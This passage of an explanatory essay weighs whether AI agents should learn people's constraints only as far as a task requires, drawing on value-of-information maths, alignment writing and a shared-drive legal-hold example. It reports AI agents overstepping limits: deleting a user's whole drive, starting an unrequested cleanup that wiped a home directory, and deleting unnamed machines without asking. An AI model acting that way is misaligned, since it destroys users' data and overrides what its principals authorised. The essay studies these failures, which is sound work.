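# Should AI agents learn human constraints only as far as the current task requires?

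## What it means to learn constraints for one task or for all

An AI agent is a program that acts on a person's behalf, for example by editing code, booking travel, or sorting and deleting files. People who give an agent a task have a goal, but there are also things they want it to leave alone while it pursues that goal. They include few of these constraints in their instructions, so the agent has to learn the rest, which usually takes somebody's time. It can learn only the constraints that bear on the current task, or it can try to learn all of them in advance.

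Suppose a manager tells an office agent to free space on the company's shared drive. The agent finds a large cache of temporary copies, which it knows it can delete because programs rebuild them when needed. It also finds an even larger old project folder that nobody has opened for years. The folder may be under a legal hold, but the agent cannot tell.

A legal hold is an organisation's internal order to keep material that may be relevant to a lawsuit or an investigation. The Sedona Conference, an American legal research institute, gives guidance on such orders in its *Commentary on Legal Holds, Second Edition* (2019). The duty to preserve files begins when the organisation reasonably anticipates litigation, which may be well before anyone sues. The organisation then notifies the people most likely to have relevant information, often by email, and tells them to suspend features such as automatic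 deletion. This procedure need not mark the folders themselves, so an agent that reads only file names, sizes and dates can miss a hold on an old folder that nobody uses.

### Goal, constraint and side effect

The goal here is to free up space on a drive. "Do not delete files under a legal hold" is a constraint, a limit on how the agent may pursue that goal. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides instructions in much the same way. In its scheme, the goal is the final state and whatever the agent has to deliver, while constraints cover permitted actions, access and approval rules, and anything the agent must preserve. It adds a third part, context, for the facts an agent needs to do the work at all, such as which drive the manager means.

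Huang and colleagues then took the instructions given to language-model agents and removed one part at a time or made it vague. Without a clear goal, the agents often failed to finish, in some cases because they stopped to ask. Without the constraints, they finished about as often as they did with complete instructions, but every run that finished broke the missing rules. The agents rarely asked about the missing constraints. A manager soon notices that an agent lacks a goal because the work stalls, but a missing constraint doesn't stall the work.

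A side effect is a change the agent makes to the world that is not part of its goal. Deleting the folder frees space, which is the goal, but also destroys documents, which is a side effect. Many side effects break no constraint. For example, clearing the cache makes programs run slowly the next morning while they rebuild it, but nobody minds. An agent can also break a constraint with almost no side effect. If it opened the salary files to check whether anyone still needed them, it would leave the drive as it was but still violate an access rule.

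*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) collects everyday examples of side effects that people mind. A self-driving car drives fast through a puddle and soaks pedestrians. A robot vacuum cleaner in Florida ran over animal droppings and kept cleaning, spreading the mess around the house. In both cases the machine was doing its task, perhaps as well as its information allowed.

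Several of the properties they use to classify such effects apply to the shared drive. One is whether anybody can reverse the effect. Programs rebuild a cache, but a deleted folder without a backup is gone. Another is whether the agent can avoid the effect and still do the job. A car cannot avoid puddles if every road to its destination has them, and the office agent cannot spare the folder if deleting the cache alone frees too little space. They also distinguish observing an effect from recognising it as unwanted. A robot may detect the scratch it has just made on a wall but have no information that people dislike scratches. Likewise, the office agent can keep a perfect log of its deletions and still lack the information that somebody needed the folder.

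Agents have already destroyed files in this way, though not always because they lacked a constraint. The OECD incident record *Google Antigravity AI Deletes User's Entire Hard Drive* (2025) describes a photographer in Greece who lost a whole drive to Google's coding agent. TechRadar's *Google's Antigravity AI deleted a developer's drive and then apologized* reports that the user had asked the agent only to clear a project's cache. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, Ticong (2026) reports a developer's complaint that his agent finished its task correctly and then began a cleanup he had never requested. The developer, who had backups, said the agent passed a wrong path to a helper program, which started deleting his home directory.

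Using the wrong file path is an execution error, and asking the user what to keep would not reliably prevent it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's statement of how its models should behave, treats such errors separately from misunderstandings, such as when a user asks an assistant to "clean up my desktop" and it deletes all the files. Learning constraints helps prevent misunderstandings but does much less to prevent errors like the wrong path.

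### Learning for this job or for any job

Task-directed learning means learning only those constraints whose answers could change what the agent does in the current task. Exhaustive learning means learning a person's constraints or preferences accurately enough for any task the agent may meet. (The alignment literature has a related pair of terms, narrow and ambitious value learning.)

Suppose clearing the cache frees enough space. A task-directed learner can then clear it and stop, with no reason to ask whether the folder is under a hold. If the cache falls short, the answer about the folder changes what the agent should do. Asking may then be worth the interruption, depending on the question's value of information, which is the expected gain from deciding after hearing the answer rather than before. An exhaustive learner asks about the folder in either case. It also asks about the mailboxes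 of people who have left, the client photographs and who may read the salary files, until it knows enough to do any job on the drive.

*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) takes the task-directed approach. The agent asks a question only when it expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty about the user's goal and improve its use of tools. This test is sensible for possibilities the agent has thought of, but it gives the agent no reason to ask about a rule it never considered, because such a rule adds nothing to its uncertainty.

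Much of the work on these questions uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from a score, called the reward. A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each situation, and the agent looks for the policy that collects the most reward over time. If the reward depends only on the disk space freed, deleting a folder under a legal hold earns as much reward as deleting a cache of the same size.

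One remedy is to add the constraint as a separate limit. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard formulation, in which actions carry a cost as well as a reward and the policy has to keep the cost under a threshold. A hard constraint holds on every run, while a soft one allows an occasional high-cost run if the average cost stays low enough. For example, "never delete held files" is hard, but "don't slow the drive down in office hours" could well be soft.

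A query is anything the agent asks a person in order to learn: a question ("may I delete this folder?"), a comparison ("would you rather lose the folder or last year's backups?") or a request for a demonstration, in which the person does the task while the agent watches. Liu and colleagues survey methods that infer constraints from demonstrations. Roughly, if an expert keeps going around a region when crossing it would have scored better, the agent infers that a rule forbids crossing it.

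As they note, many different pairs of reward and constraint can explain the same behaviour. A colleague who clears the cache and leaves the folder may know about a legal hold, or she may have found the cache quicker to clear. Watching her again will not show which explanation is right if both predict the same behaviour. Most methods in the survey avoid this problem by assuming that the agent already knows the reward. In the shared drive example, asking the colleague would be enough if she knows the answer.

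### When the job or the surroundings change

When the task changes, the agent's goal changes, but the person's constraints stay the same. Suppose that next month the manager asks the agent to move the drive to a new server and drop everything out of date. If the folder was under a hold before, it still is. But if the agent cleared the cache without ever asking about the folder, it now has to decide what to do with the folder.

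Distribution shift means that the agent meets situations different from those it learned in. Suppose the company buys a smaller firm whose staff kept finished work in a folder called "cache". When the manager again asks for free space, the task is the same, but the agent's belief that caches are disposable is now dangerous. Saisubramanian and colleagues name distribution shift as one of the main reasons agents don't know their side effects in advance. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner that caught the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor in South Korea. The problem was discovered only after the product was in use in Asia.

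Legal holds change over time, so what an agent learns about a particular folder can go out of date. The Sedona Conference advises organisations to review hold notices periodically and to release a hold when the duty to preserve ends. An agent that has correctly learned that a folder can be deleted may be wrong a month later if a new dispute has begun, but the general rule against deleting held files still applies.

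### Asking little and asking more

The argument for task-directed learning starts with the limits of the people who must answer the agent's questions. Huang and colleagues observe that users may lack the time or knowledge to specify everything. A manager, for example, may not know which folders the lawyers care about. Asking more questions also does not reliably improve the work. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), an agent asked a simulated user clarifying questions before starting a programming task. Its performance often levelled off or fell as it asked more, partly because the answers filled its context with irrelevant material. The experiment covers only software tasks and a single round of questions, so it cannot show that a person's answers would be useless for a later job. Asking too often may also make the answers uninformative, since users who must confirm every trivial action may,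 as OpenAI points out, get into the habit of approving everything.

The argument for learning more than the current task requires is that a constraint the agent misses now may matter later, when it may be too late to ask. Asking about a folder doesn't help after the agent has deleted it, and the person who knew why the folder mattered may have left the company by the time the question becomes relevant. Some side effects also make later tasks harder or impossible. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) mentions this problem among the existing lines of research. A general answer can also take less effort in the long run than a series of narrow ones. If the manager explains once that the legal department keeps a list of held files and where to find it, the agent can consult the list for every later job on the drive.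 An agent that asks only "may I delete this folder?" gets a yes or a no and will have to ask again on later jobs.

### Known unknowns and blind spots

The danger of asking few questions depends on what the agent does about the questions it doesn't ask. Suppose two agents are clearing the shared drive, and each asks the manager only whether it may delete the old folder. The manager tells both to keep it. Both clear the cache instead, and the drive has room again.

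The more careful agent keeps a list of items whose status it has not established, including a departed colleague's mailbox and some spreadsheets that a program reads at the end of each quarter. It asked only about the folder, because only that answer affected the job, and marked the rest as undecided. The constraints on those items are known unknowns, because the agent knows it has not learned them. The careless agent works from file sizes and dates and keeps no list. Its model of the drive does not include the possibility that somebody needs the spreadsheets, so the same constraint is a blind spot, which the agent does not know it has.

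A manager who read the two conversations would find them identical. But the agents act differently next month, when they are told to delete everything out of date. The careful agent can ask about the spreadsheets or leave them where they are, while the careless one deletes them.

Saisubramanian and colleagues make nearly the same distinction between research methods. In some earlier work, the agent's model already includes the features that the agent is unsure it may alter, so the agent can hold off and ask about them. Their own work concerns agents without this prior knowledge. Their example is a robot that has to push a box across a room as quickly as possible. Its model includes everything relevant to speed but not the box's effect on the rug, which the robot learns about only from feedback after deployment. They consider this usual for deployed agents, because designers tend to leave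 out details unrelated to the assigned task.

This is awkward for task-directed learning, which also tells the agent to ignore what does not bear on the task. The agent can save people's time by not asking about such things, and it can ask later if it has noted what it skipped. But leaving them out of its picture of the world leads to cases like the robot and the rug. An agent can ask fewer questions without shortening the list of things it might one day have to ask about. That list has limits, since Saisubramanian and colleagues think it practically impossible to identify every negative side effect at design time. Exhaustive learning has the same limit, because an agent can ask only about things that it or somebody else has thought of.

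Noticing an open question does not help an agent that then assumes the answer is yes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a family of models released in July, describes a case from the company's internal use. A user authorised an agent to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers, in this case remote ones). The agent could not find them where it looked, so it picked three other machines without asking, killed the processes running on them and removed working files. It later acknowledged that some unsaved work might be lost.

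The user had named the machines, and the agent went ahead even though the names did not match, so ignorance of the constraint is a poor explanation. OpenAI attributed such behaviour partly to overeagerness and partly to the model's assumption that it may do anything nobody has explicitly and unambiguously prohibited. It added that the absolute rates were low, and by September it was reporting that a later model, GPT-6 Astra, was significantly less likely in its tests to take potentially destructive actions. A list of undecided constraints does not help an agent that works on the July model's assumption, because it treats "undecided" as "permitted".

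## Choosing between one task, one role and human values as a whole

Before an agent starts asking people questions, its designers have to choose how broadly it should learn. It could learn what a person is trying to do this week, the norms of a job or community, or everything the person values. The choice matters most when the agent's work changes, so it helps to follow one agent through such a change.

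Suppose an assistant has booked a couple's travel for a year. It has learned that they avoid flights before eight in the morning, will accept a stopover to save a few hundred pounds, and want hotel bookings they can cancel. The couple then ask it to manage their household money as well. Several constraints now matter that never came up when it booked travel. The rent money must stay out of risky investments. One savings account looks idle but will pay for care for one partner's father. The partners have agreed that neither spends more than £500 without telling the other. The assistant must not steer them into a fund to earn a commission for the company that made the assistant.

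### Present goals and long-term preferences

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, contrasted narrow and ambitious value learning in 2015. His article *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, on the alignment reference website Arbital, puts them at two ends of a spectrum. In ambitious value learning, an AI learns a person's preferences over very long-term outcomes well enough to keep pursuing them if the person died tomorrow. In narrow value learning, it learns the person's current subgoals and the values that guide them, such as wanting an appointment on Tuesday and preferring not to inconvenience anybody.

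Christiano thinks the ambitious version is very hard. People give inconsistent answers to simple questions, such as how to balance their own welfare against other people's, and in unfamiliar situations they may have no settled view for a machine to learn. He doesn't see how to solve the problem even with unlimited computing power. An ambitious learner in the couple's house would have to work out whether the couple would rather retire early or leave more to their children, which they may never have decided.

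Christiano himself points out an obvious weakness in the narrow version. A clever enough machine could make much better long-term plans than people can, and people will want to use those plans. An AI that only helps with this week's subgoals seems to miss most of that value. He replies that people's current goals include far-reaching ones, such as staying in effective control of the AI systems they use, gaining resources, and better understanding the world and their own wishes. An AI could learn these goals and pursue them as cleverly as it can, and whatever it gained would remain under human control. It would not have to settle questions on which people's intuitions conflict, and it could keep asking people as circumstances changed.

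He adds that an AI might help people reason about their values with fewer mistakes, even if it could not infer those values directly. People working with such assistants might also make the sophisticated long-term plans themselves and leave only the short-term parts to the AI.

The argument about control works well in the household example. An assistant that has learned what it means for the couple to stay in charge of their money would show them large transfers beforehand and avoid locking their savings away for ten years. It could even have begun to learn this from the travel bookings, since people want hotel rooms they can cancel for much the same reason they want savings they can withdraw. But understanding control would not tell the assistant that the idle account is for her father's care. It would only help keep the mistake reversible. The assistant also needs a good concept of control,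 because if it sends the couple forty transfers a day to approve, they are in charge in name only. Christiano accepts that an AI would need a robust notion of "meaningful control", and he ends by admitting that nobody yet understands well how narrow learning relates to controlling very capable systems.

### What learning in one domain promises

In *What is narrow value learning?*, Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, defines narrow learning as whatever produces the behaviour people want in some domain, with no expectation that the behaviour will generalise to novel circumstances. The simplest form is imitation, which limits the AI to what its supervisor can do. Learning from a supervisor's judgements can take the AI further, because she can often recognise a good result that she could not have produced. Domains range from the tiny, such as working out what food somebody likes, to the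 enormous, such as helping with a person's life goals. If the domain covers every possible situation, narrow learning differs little from ambitious learning.

A commenter pointed out that this differs from Christiano's definition, which concerns goals and would exclude a program that only copies actions. Shah replied that the two definitions refer to the same thing, because a program that copied well enough would have to learn the goals anyway. But the difference matters when the task changes. A program that copies how the couple book flights has no actions to copy when it gets to the mortgage, while one that has inferred how much they dislike being tied down can apply that to the new task.

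On Shah's definition, then, a year of good travel bookings gives no assurance that the assistant will manage the bank account well. Some of what it learned could even do harm. The couple put up with discomfort to save money when they fly, and an assistant that applies this preference to insurance may buy them the cheapest policy, with an excess they can't afford.

Language models seem to generalise better than this definition guarantees, at least on widely shared rules. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) took a small model that had been trained to be helpful but not to be safe, and trained it on 1,000 examples. Half were ordinary helpful answers and half were responses to one category of harmful request, either harassment or illegal acts. They removed any harassment example that also involved weapons, and any illegal-acts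 example that also involved misinformation. The models still became safer on a broad benchmark and on the filtered-out categories.

Their explanation is that a language model learns to simulate many characters from its original training text, and a few hundred examples are enough to bring out one of them. A character who won't help with harassment probably won't help with weapons either. This is encouraging for constraints that most decent people share. But no character in the training text knows which account pays for the father's care, so Shah's limit still applies to that constraint.

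### Small tasks and hidden conditions

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on alignment, proposed limiting the job instead of the learning domain. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes this approach for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do many kinds of work. The system would follow a series of human orders, each achievable with a bounded amount of effort. If somebody asks for one pink car, it paints one car pink and stops. The alternative is a "Sovereign", which pursues long-term goals on its own judgement.

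A task-directed AI should need to learn few human values, because it can ask its users before and during the work and needs only enough power for the job. Describing how to cure cancer without killing patients is still difficult, but it may be easier than describing everything people care about. The article calls this a step down from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". Asking helps only if the AI recognises that a situation is ambiguous, so blind spots remain a problem.

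Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about the proposal in the comments. Christiano doubted that an AI could carry out orders safely without being good at predicting its user, since it would have to predict what the user would call harm. Yudkowsky thought an easier rule might be enough, in which the AI avoids needless effects, reports the large ones it expects, and lets a person check them. He gave better than even odds that predicting harm well enough to make checking unnecessary would be a lot harder. Researchers have since tried to build the avoidance of needless effects into agents as a penalty on impact.

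Christiano also objected that a person would have to take part in every decision of any length. He suggested an AI that consults its user only occasionally and otherwise acts on the answer it predicts. Yudkowsky replied with an example of ten barrels that a person can look into and the AI cannot. The first nine hold red balls, so the AI predicts red for the tenth, which holds white ones. The person sees an obvious blunder, although the prediction was reasonable given the AI's evidence. Yudkowsky also imagined a remark that a person makes about once in a hundred rounds. For any single round, the best prediction is that the person won't make the remark, but predicting this for all hundred could be disastrous.

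That second example closely fits household money. Suppose one partner reviews the payments and objects to about one in a hundred, usually because it would come out of the care money. The best guess about any given payment is that she won't object. An assistant that always acts on its best guess will therefore never hold back a payment she would object to, and over a few years it may empty the account. Christiano expected ordinary prediction errors to be regrettable but not catastrophic, and he may be right on the scale he had in mind, but the couple would still have lost the money.

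The idea of a bounded task also stops applying in the household example, because "look after our money" has no end, unlike "pay the gas bill". The couple would have to break their request into separate orders, which is much of the work they wanted to hand over.

Yudkowsky had already argued in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". He imagines a device that makes any specified outcome happen, by whatever route. A man in a wheelchair uses it to get his mother out of a burning building, and defines the outcome as her distance from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. If he adds a condition that the building must not explode, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Each new condition rules out one bad route but leaves many others, and he cannot know beforehand which of his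 values he will need to tell good routes from bad ones.

This objection is stronger when the machine searches a wider range of plans. A human rescuer never considers blowing up the house, so it is safe to ask a neighbour to "get my mother out". An assistant told to increase the couple's savings by December might consider cancelling the home insurance, pausing pension contributions or falling behind on the care home fees. A more capable assistant would consider more plans, including some that the couple would never think to forbid. A task-directed AI is meant partly to keep this search narrow, which is how Yudkowsky can hold both views.

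In a note from May 2024, Yudkowsky says that people have misread the essay as a claim that machines could not predict or understand human values. He meant that the values a machine would have to act on are complicated. A current language model will readily predict that most couples would be upset to lose their home insurance, but this only protects them if the assistant uses the prediction when it looks for savings.

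He advises thinking about Sovereigns first and writing down every problem that comes up, because people who start from limited tasks tend to shorten the list too early. The careful agent on the shared drive similarly kept a list of undecided constraints.

### Gaps that shared norms can fill

People often give each other incomplete instructions, and it usually goes well. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, explain this with the economics and law of contracts. A complete contract would specify what each party owes in every possible situation. Nobody can write one, because nobody can foresee everything and drafting takes time. Even an order for "100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200" leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. They argue that an AI's reward has gaps for much the same reasons, so designers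 should expect them instead of treating them as mistakes.

Their main example is a robot that earns reward for carrying boxes across a room. After training, a vase appears in its path, and the robot knocks it over because breaking it doesn't reduce the reward. A human worker paid on the same terms walks around it. Her contract doesn't mention vases, but it has implied terms, which come from the law and from what people around her would condemn. She expects to pay for the breakage, lose the job or feel ashamed. A robot has no such expectations, so its designers would have to make it count such condemnation against an action.

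The analogy gives some support to asking little at first. Parties sometimes leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later and can renegotiate then. The couple don't have to explain in March what should happen to a bonus that may arrive in December, as long as the assistant checks with them before moving the money.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that giving an AI a fixed list of norms is as hopeless as writing the complete contract. Breaking the vase may be right if the boxes hold urgent medical equipment, but even then it may be wrong if the vase is sacred to the patients. They want a machine that can work out how a community would judge an action in its context. *Alignment is social* (Hadfield, 2025) calls this ability normative competence. A newcomer to a community can work out its rules by watching, especially by watching what people punish. Hadfield's laboratory is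 testing whether language-model agents do better as newcomers to a group when they have a component that directs their attention to punishment.

In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) hid a negotiated term in real contracts and asked people and language models to predict it from the rest of the document. Ordinary people were right about half the time, twice the rate expected by chance. Experienced lawyers were right 59% of the time, and language models 88%. The models were almost always right when the hidden term was commercially normal, but only about 60% of the time when the parties had chosen something unusual. Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about how deals work.

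An assistant has less to go on, because the couple's request is one sentence long, while a contract has pages of terms related to the missing one. The models were less accurate when they had to guess without the contract. Still, the pattern is likely to carry over. Keeping the rent out of risky investments is the normal term, and an assistant could supply it without asking. The £500 agreement is unusual, and although a model might guess that couples discuss large purchases, it could not guess the figure.

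The pattern also supports the view that broad common-sense norms are easier to learn than one person's exact preferences. A model can learn the norms from a vast amount of text and video without taking up the couple's time, whereas only the couple know their private arrangements. Once a model has a good concept of what most people find uncontroversial, designers need only make it stay within that concept, and this step need not get harder as the norms get more complicated. Even if an agent must already know most of what people value to judge which side effects are acceptable, it doesn't follow that it might as well learn the rest, because some preferences are much harder to learn than others.

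An agent that searches widely can have trouble staying within the limits of its task or role, because it may find plans that pass its test of acceptability but break an unwritten rule. Doing nothing when unsure is not always safe either, since the agent can put off an investment but not a mortgage payment due today.

### The norms of a role

Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, think that learning a person's preferences is fine for some jobs, such as travel planning. People who book a trip are usually willing to trade time against comfort, or quality against cost, so a single score can represent what they want. A theorem on incomplete objectives shows that a badly learned score can still do harm, but the harm from a limited system will mostly be local. The score becomes a problem when the system moves to another context, because the ratings it learned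 from measure how good something was as a travel plan, not what is good for the travelers over the years. Designers could learn a separate score for each context and let the user switch between them, but the researchers think this only combines several narrow solutions.

For assistants with a wider remit, Tan and colleagues propose a different target, the standards that suit the system's social role. A general-purpose assistant should meet the ideal of a good assistant, who recognizes how little she knows about the person she works for and doesn't assume without good reason that their preferences in one part of life apply in another. When a choice is hard, she helps the person make it and doesn't pretend to know the answer. She also respects other people's interests. The couple's assistant would then start work on the bank account with a rule against assuming that their preferences about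 flights apply to insurance. It would still have to learn what this couple wants, which Tan and colleagues treat as a separate matter.

The law already has a well-developed role for handling somebody else's money. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) defines a fiduciary duty as the legal obligation of a person with authority to act for somebody else, in a relationship of trust that both sides accept. Loyalty is the part of this role that bears on the commission. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers train models to be helpful, harmless and honest, but none of these principles addresses a conflict of interest between the user and the company behind the agent. It proposes adding loyalty, along with disclosure of whether the agent is acting for the user. The couple might never think to mention loyalty as a constraint, and a year of travel bookings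 might never reveal it.

A role helps only if somebody knows which one applies. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) argues that the social role of AI systems is underspecified, so the norms of honesty that go with it are underspecified too. It may be kind for a friend to tell a couple "You'll be fine" about their pension, but a financial adviser should check before saying so. The couple's assistant could be a friend, an adviser, a bookkeeper or a salesperson for its maker. Its role may also change without the couple ever saying so, because people seldom hand over their finances in one step. They ask the assistant to pay for a hotel, then to watch the card balance, then to deal with the gas bill, until it is managing their money without anyone having chosen its duties.

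Even an adviser with a well-defined role has to find out what the client needs. Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, tested language-model advisers on 64 people in a laboratory. The models often matched human advisers at drawing out preferences, but could struggle when a person's needs conflicted. When they got the preferences wrong, their advice had little effect or directed people towards unsuitable investments. Participants preferred and trusted extroverted advisers, even though those advisers gave worse advice. The couple's satisfaction with their assistant would therefore be weak evidence that it had understood what the care account was for.

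## Working out whether a question is worth asking

However broad its remit, an agent still has to decide whether each question is worth someone's time. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, has a way to calculate this. Raiffa and Schlaifer, in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961, reissued 2000), developed such methods for sampling problems, such as how many items from a batch a buyer should test before accepting the rest. In 1966 Ronald Howard applied the same reasoning to a construction company bidding for a contract, and calculated the most it should pay to learn the lowest rival bid. An agent deciding whether to ask a question faces much the same problem, except that getting the answer takes a person's time rather than money.

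The office agent on the shared drive can use this method if somebody puts the possible results on one scale. Suppose that deleting the old project folder is worth 10 if no legal hold covers it and −100 if one does, and that the agent puts the chance of a hold at 0.3. Deleting the cache is worth 8 either way, and the agent needs only one of the two to finish the job. (The figures are invented.)

| Act | No hold (0.7) | Hold (0.3) | Expected value |
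|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the folder | 10 | −100 | −23 |
| Delete the cache | 8 | 8 | 8 |

If the agent doesn't ask, it should delete the cache, for a value of 8. If it could learn for certain whether a hold applies, it would delete the folder in the 70% of cases where there is none and the cache in the rest, for an average value of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 = 9.4. The answer therefore adds 1.4. If the manager's lost time is valued at 2, the agent should delete the cache without asking.

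The general formula for this quantity, the expected value of perfect information, is

$$\text{EVPI} = \sum_s p(s)\,\max_a U(a,s) \;-\; \max_a \sum_s p(s)\,U(a,s)$$

Here *s* is a possible state of the world (hold or no hold), *p(s)* its probability, *a* an act, and *U(a,s)* what the act is worth in that state. In the first term, the agent picks its act after learning the state; in the second, it has to pick beforehand.

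People's answers are often wrong or incomplete. The expected value of imperfect information allows for this by averaging over the answers *y* that the agent might hear, and letting it choose on its revised beliefs after each one:

$$\text{EVII} = \sum_y p(y)\,\max_a \sum_s p(s\mid y)\,U(a,s) \;-\; \max_a \sum_s p(s)\,U(a,s)$$

Suppose the manager is right about holds nine times in ten, whether or not the folder is under a hold. If she says "go ahead", the chance of a hold falls from 30% to about 4.5%. Deleting the folder is then worth 5 on average, which is still less than the cache, so her answer is worth nothing today even if asking her takes no effort. She would have to be right about 96% of the time for her answer to change what the agent does. The legal department may be reliable enough to make the same question worth asking.

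*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) turns these formulas into a rule for language-model agents. The model lists what the user might want, gives each possibility a probability, and predicts how the user would reply to each candidate question. It subtracts a penalty for asking from the value of the answer and asks the question with the highest net value. If no question has a positive net value, it acts. In tests on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and shopping, this rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task and penalty size.

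### Why free information does not hurt on average

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a proof that free information never lowers expected utility. As Skyrms explains in *The Value of Knowledge*, deciding after a free observation is at least as good, on average, as deciding now, and strictly better if the result might affect the decision. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 article by Hosiasson.

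The proof is short. Let *g(y,a)* be the contribution that act *a* makes to expected utility through the cases in which the answer is *y*. Then

$$\sum_y \max_a g(y,a) \;\ge\; \max_a \sum_y g(y,a)$$

The agent chooses a separate act for each answer on the left, and one act for all answers on the right. It could always ignore the answer and do what it was going to do anyway, so choosing freely after each answer can't make it worse off on average. A particular answer can still mislead it, for example when the manager wrongly says there is no hold.

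One condition Skyrms lists for the theorem is that making the observation must not change the situation. He illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. When asked a last time whether he is sure it is dry, Costello replies that he lit it a little while ago to check. Asking about the folder on the shared drive could also change the situation, because a lawyer who hears that somebody wants to delete it might place a hold on it as a precaution. That may be a good result, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

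The agent must also expect to revise its beliefs correctly and then choose the best act. Language models have more trouble meeting this condition, since their work can get worse as they receive more answers, as it did in *Asking What Matters*. For such an agent, even a free answer has a drawback. Wheeler, a philosopher, reports as Bayesian lore that every apparent exception to Good's principle hides a drawback of this sort.

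The theorem also depends on the theory of choice. Good used one in which the act and the state of the world together determine the outcome. Skyrms shows that the result fails in evidential decision theory, which rates an act partly by what it is evidence of. Someone who follows it may refuse a free look inside a box because choosing to look would itself be evidence that the contents are bad.

### Answers that lead to the same act

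If the same act is best after every possible answer, the two terms in each formula are equal and the answer is worth nothing. For example, if deleting the cache were worth 12, a task-directed learner would delete it whatever the manager said about the folder. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (a POMDP models a series of decisions made with partial information) extends the point to preferences. A person's preferences about outcomes that can't occur in a given situation have no bearing on the choice.

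A fact can greatly affect the outcome and still not be worth asking about. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sweet factory choosing a blend. The factory's best possible profit is $2,800 at today's prices, but it would be $3,250 if glucose syrup were still at the price in the factory's records. The best blend is the same at both syrup prices, so a planner loses nothing by not asking about the syrup. The price of maltose, another ingredient, does change the best blend, so it is worth asking about.

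Tang and colleagues built 43 planning tasks around this distinction. In each one, a person or a simulated person knows facts that are missing from the agent's records. Some of these facts change the best plan. Most of those have a "twin", a similar fact about another object that sounds just as important but doesn't change the best plan. For instance, two vehicles have to be back at the depot earlier than the records state, but only one of the return times affects the routes.

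The four language models in the test discovered 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of the twins before submitting a first plan, leaving aside one model that hardly asked anything. Asking more questions did not solve the problem. On a group of larger tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11 questions per task but learned only 37% of the facts that mattered. It planned almost perfectly when given all the facts at the start, so it could evidently work out what followed from a fact, but it was poor at predicting which facts would matter.

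### When to stop asking

Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, used the value of information to decide when a program knew enough about a person's preferences. They applied this to prenatal tests, which could detect a chromosomal abnormality such as Down's syndrome but carried a risk of miscarriage. Which test a woman should have, if any, depended on how she rated the model's 108 possible outcomes.

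The program starts with a probability distribution over the ratings a woman might give, estimated from other women's answers. It asks her to choose between one outcome for certain and a gamble between the best and worst outcomes. After each reply, it revises the distribution, works out the best course of action on average, and looks for the question with the highest value of information. It can move to a different outcome each time, whereas the usual interview method stays with one outcome until it finds the exact point where the person is indifferent between the two options.

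The program decides when to stop asking by estimating regret, which is how much worse its recommendation is than the best available option. It draws many possible sets of ratings from its current distribution, calculates the regret under each, and takes the average. When the average falls below a threshold, it stops asking and makes the recommendation.

This average regret equals the expected value of perfect information about the woman's preferences, so no question or series of questions can be worth more. If the threshold equals the utility lost by asking one question, the program can stop there because, by its own estimates, no further questioning would gain more utility than it loses.

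Chajewska and colleagues tested the method on the ratings of 51 pregnant women. Depending on the woman's age, the program needed an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions with the looser of two thresholds and 5.9 to 9.0 with the stricter one. On a scale where the worst outcome counts as 0 and the best as 1, the average loss was small, at most 0.04 with the looser threshold. But the worst loss was 0.28 with the looser threshold and 0.087 with the stricter one. Because the rule controls an average, it can stop too early for somebody whose preferences are unusual, as those of the couple in the previous section, with their account for a father's care, could well be.

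A newer method achieves a similar reduction in questions with language models. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) tested it on simulated cooking tasks in which the user had undisclosed preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Without examples of other users' preferences, the agent satisfied about as many of the user's preferences as one that always asked, while asking roughly an eleventh as many questions.

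### Asking today or waiting

The shared-drive calculation has so far covered one task. Suppose that next month the manager may also want space on a backup server. The only thing the agent could clear there is a copy of the old folder, and any hold on the folder also covers the copy. Deleting the copy is worth 10 or −100, as before, and leaving it is worth 0.

Without an answer, the agent should leave the copy alone, because deleting it has an expected value of −23. With an answer, it deletes the copy in the 70% of cases where there is no hold, and gains 7 on average. The same answer is worth 1.4 in today's task and 7 in the later one, because the agent has a good alternative today, the cache, but none on the server.

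Let *q* be the probability that the later task arrives. The table compares the agent's options with a baseline in which it clears the cache today, never asks, and leaves the copy alone.

| What the agent does | Expected gain over the baseline |
|---|---|
| Asks today | 1.4 − 2 + 7*q* = 7*q* − 0.6 |
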